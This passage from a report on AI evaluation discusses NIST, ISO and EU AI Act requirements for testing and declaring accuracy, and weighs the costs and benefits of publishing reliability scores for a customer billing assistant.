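A third document, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), is closer to what the company needs. It presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own goals. Pan and colleagues summarize the stages as setting objectives, building evaluations for the context, taking measurements and questioning the evidence. The comment period closed on October 6, and a final version does not appear to be out yet.

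NIST has also planned a general standard on AI testing, but by August 2026 it had only a draft outline. The standard will give organizations a framework rather than focus on specific test methods.

International guidance has a similar gap. The best-practice document on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. That may be sensible in a technical manual, but interpretation is where a buyer needs help.

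### What ISO and the EU ask for

ISO/IEC 42119 is a series of international documents on testing AI that is being published in parts. Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, appeared in 2025. According to MLCommons, which takes part in the work, ISO sets broad objectives and qualitative requirements, and benchmark organizations turn them into measurements. If the series follows that plan, a vendor could test its product as recommended and still have to decide for itself whether a critical failure rate of 0.5% is acceptable.

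The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties, but only on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 13* requires the instructions to also give the system's intended purpose and the level of accuracy users can expect.

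These duties cover part of what an honest score needs. A declared metric and purpose make it harder to advertise a bare "98% reliable". But Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, confidence level or number of tests. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so much will depend on what those require. A provider that declared 96% accuracy on billing disputes, without an upper bound or severity classes, might well satisfy the wording of Article 15.

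The duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed even if the standards are late again.

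Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that keeps changing its assistant might lose this exemption quickly, depending on which changes count as significant.

The billing assistant probably isn't high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because it only explains bills and recommends transfers. Credit scoring that could deny someone a loan is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. If the company used the same model to decide which customers could pay in installments, it would need to check whether that counted as assessing their creditworthiness. For the billing assistant, the company's main duty since August 2026 has been to tell customers in the EU that they are talking to an AI.

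### Is an imperfect score better than none?

The strongest practical objection to detailed scores is their cost. If an expert takes ten minutes to judge a conversation, the sample of 600 takes 100 hours and a sample of 3,000 takes 500. Judging 3,000 new conversations after every weekly update would take 26,000 hours a year, the work of about 14 full-time employees. A large company might accept that expense for a product that could leak accounts. But a rule requiring it would push small vendors, who couldn't afford it, out of the market or make them update less often.

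The company can reduce testing by fully retesting only after major changes and by relying on access controls instead of test counts for the rarest failures. But it then has to decide which changes are major, and it has an incentive to call them minor. An agreed list of changes that invalidate the score, such as a new model or new permissions, would limit its discretion.

Companies can game any score that affects sales. Hidden test questions make this harder, and in July 2026 NIST launched a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Participation is voluntary, and the first three tasks involve analyzing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the program can't yet help buyers choose a billing assistant.

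Hiding the questions also doesn't stop a company from choosing an easy group of customers or dropping awkward conversations. The most effective protection would probably be an outside auditor who draws the sample and marks the results. The auditor would need access to private conversations, which adds cost and requires privacy safeguards.

The case for publishing even a rough score is that buyers will choose a product with or without one. Without a score, they have to rely on demonstrations, reputation and the vendor's promises, none of which includes a failure rate. A rough score can help them avoid the worst products, and a vendor required to publish one has to run at least some tests.

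People may drop a precaution because of the score. If the company saw "96% reliable" and removed the staff who check for leaked accounts, it would be worse off than with no score. This risk is small when failures are minor and easy to correct, so a simple grade is probably enough for a tool that suggests email subject lines. For a product that can expose private accounts, a grade without a separate entry for critical failures could do more harm than good. A buyer who gets only a grade can still ask the vendor for the missing items before signing a contract.
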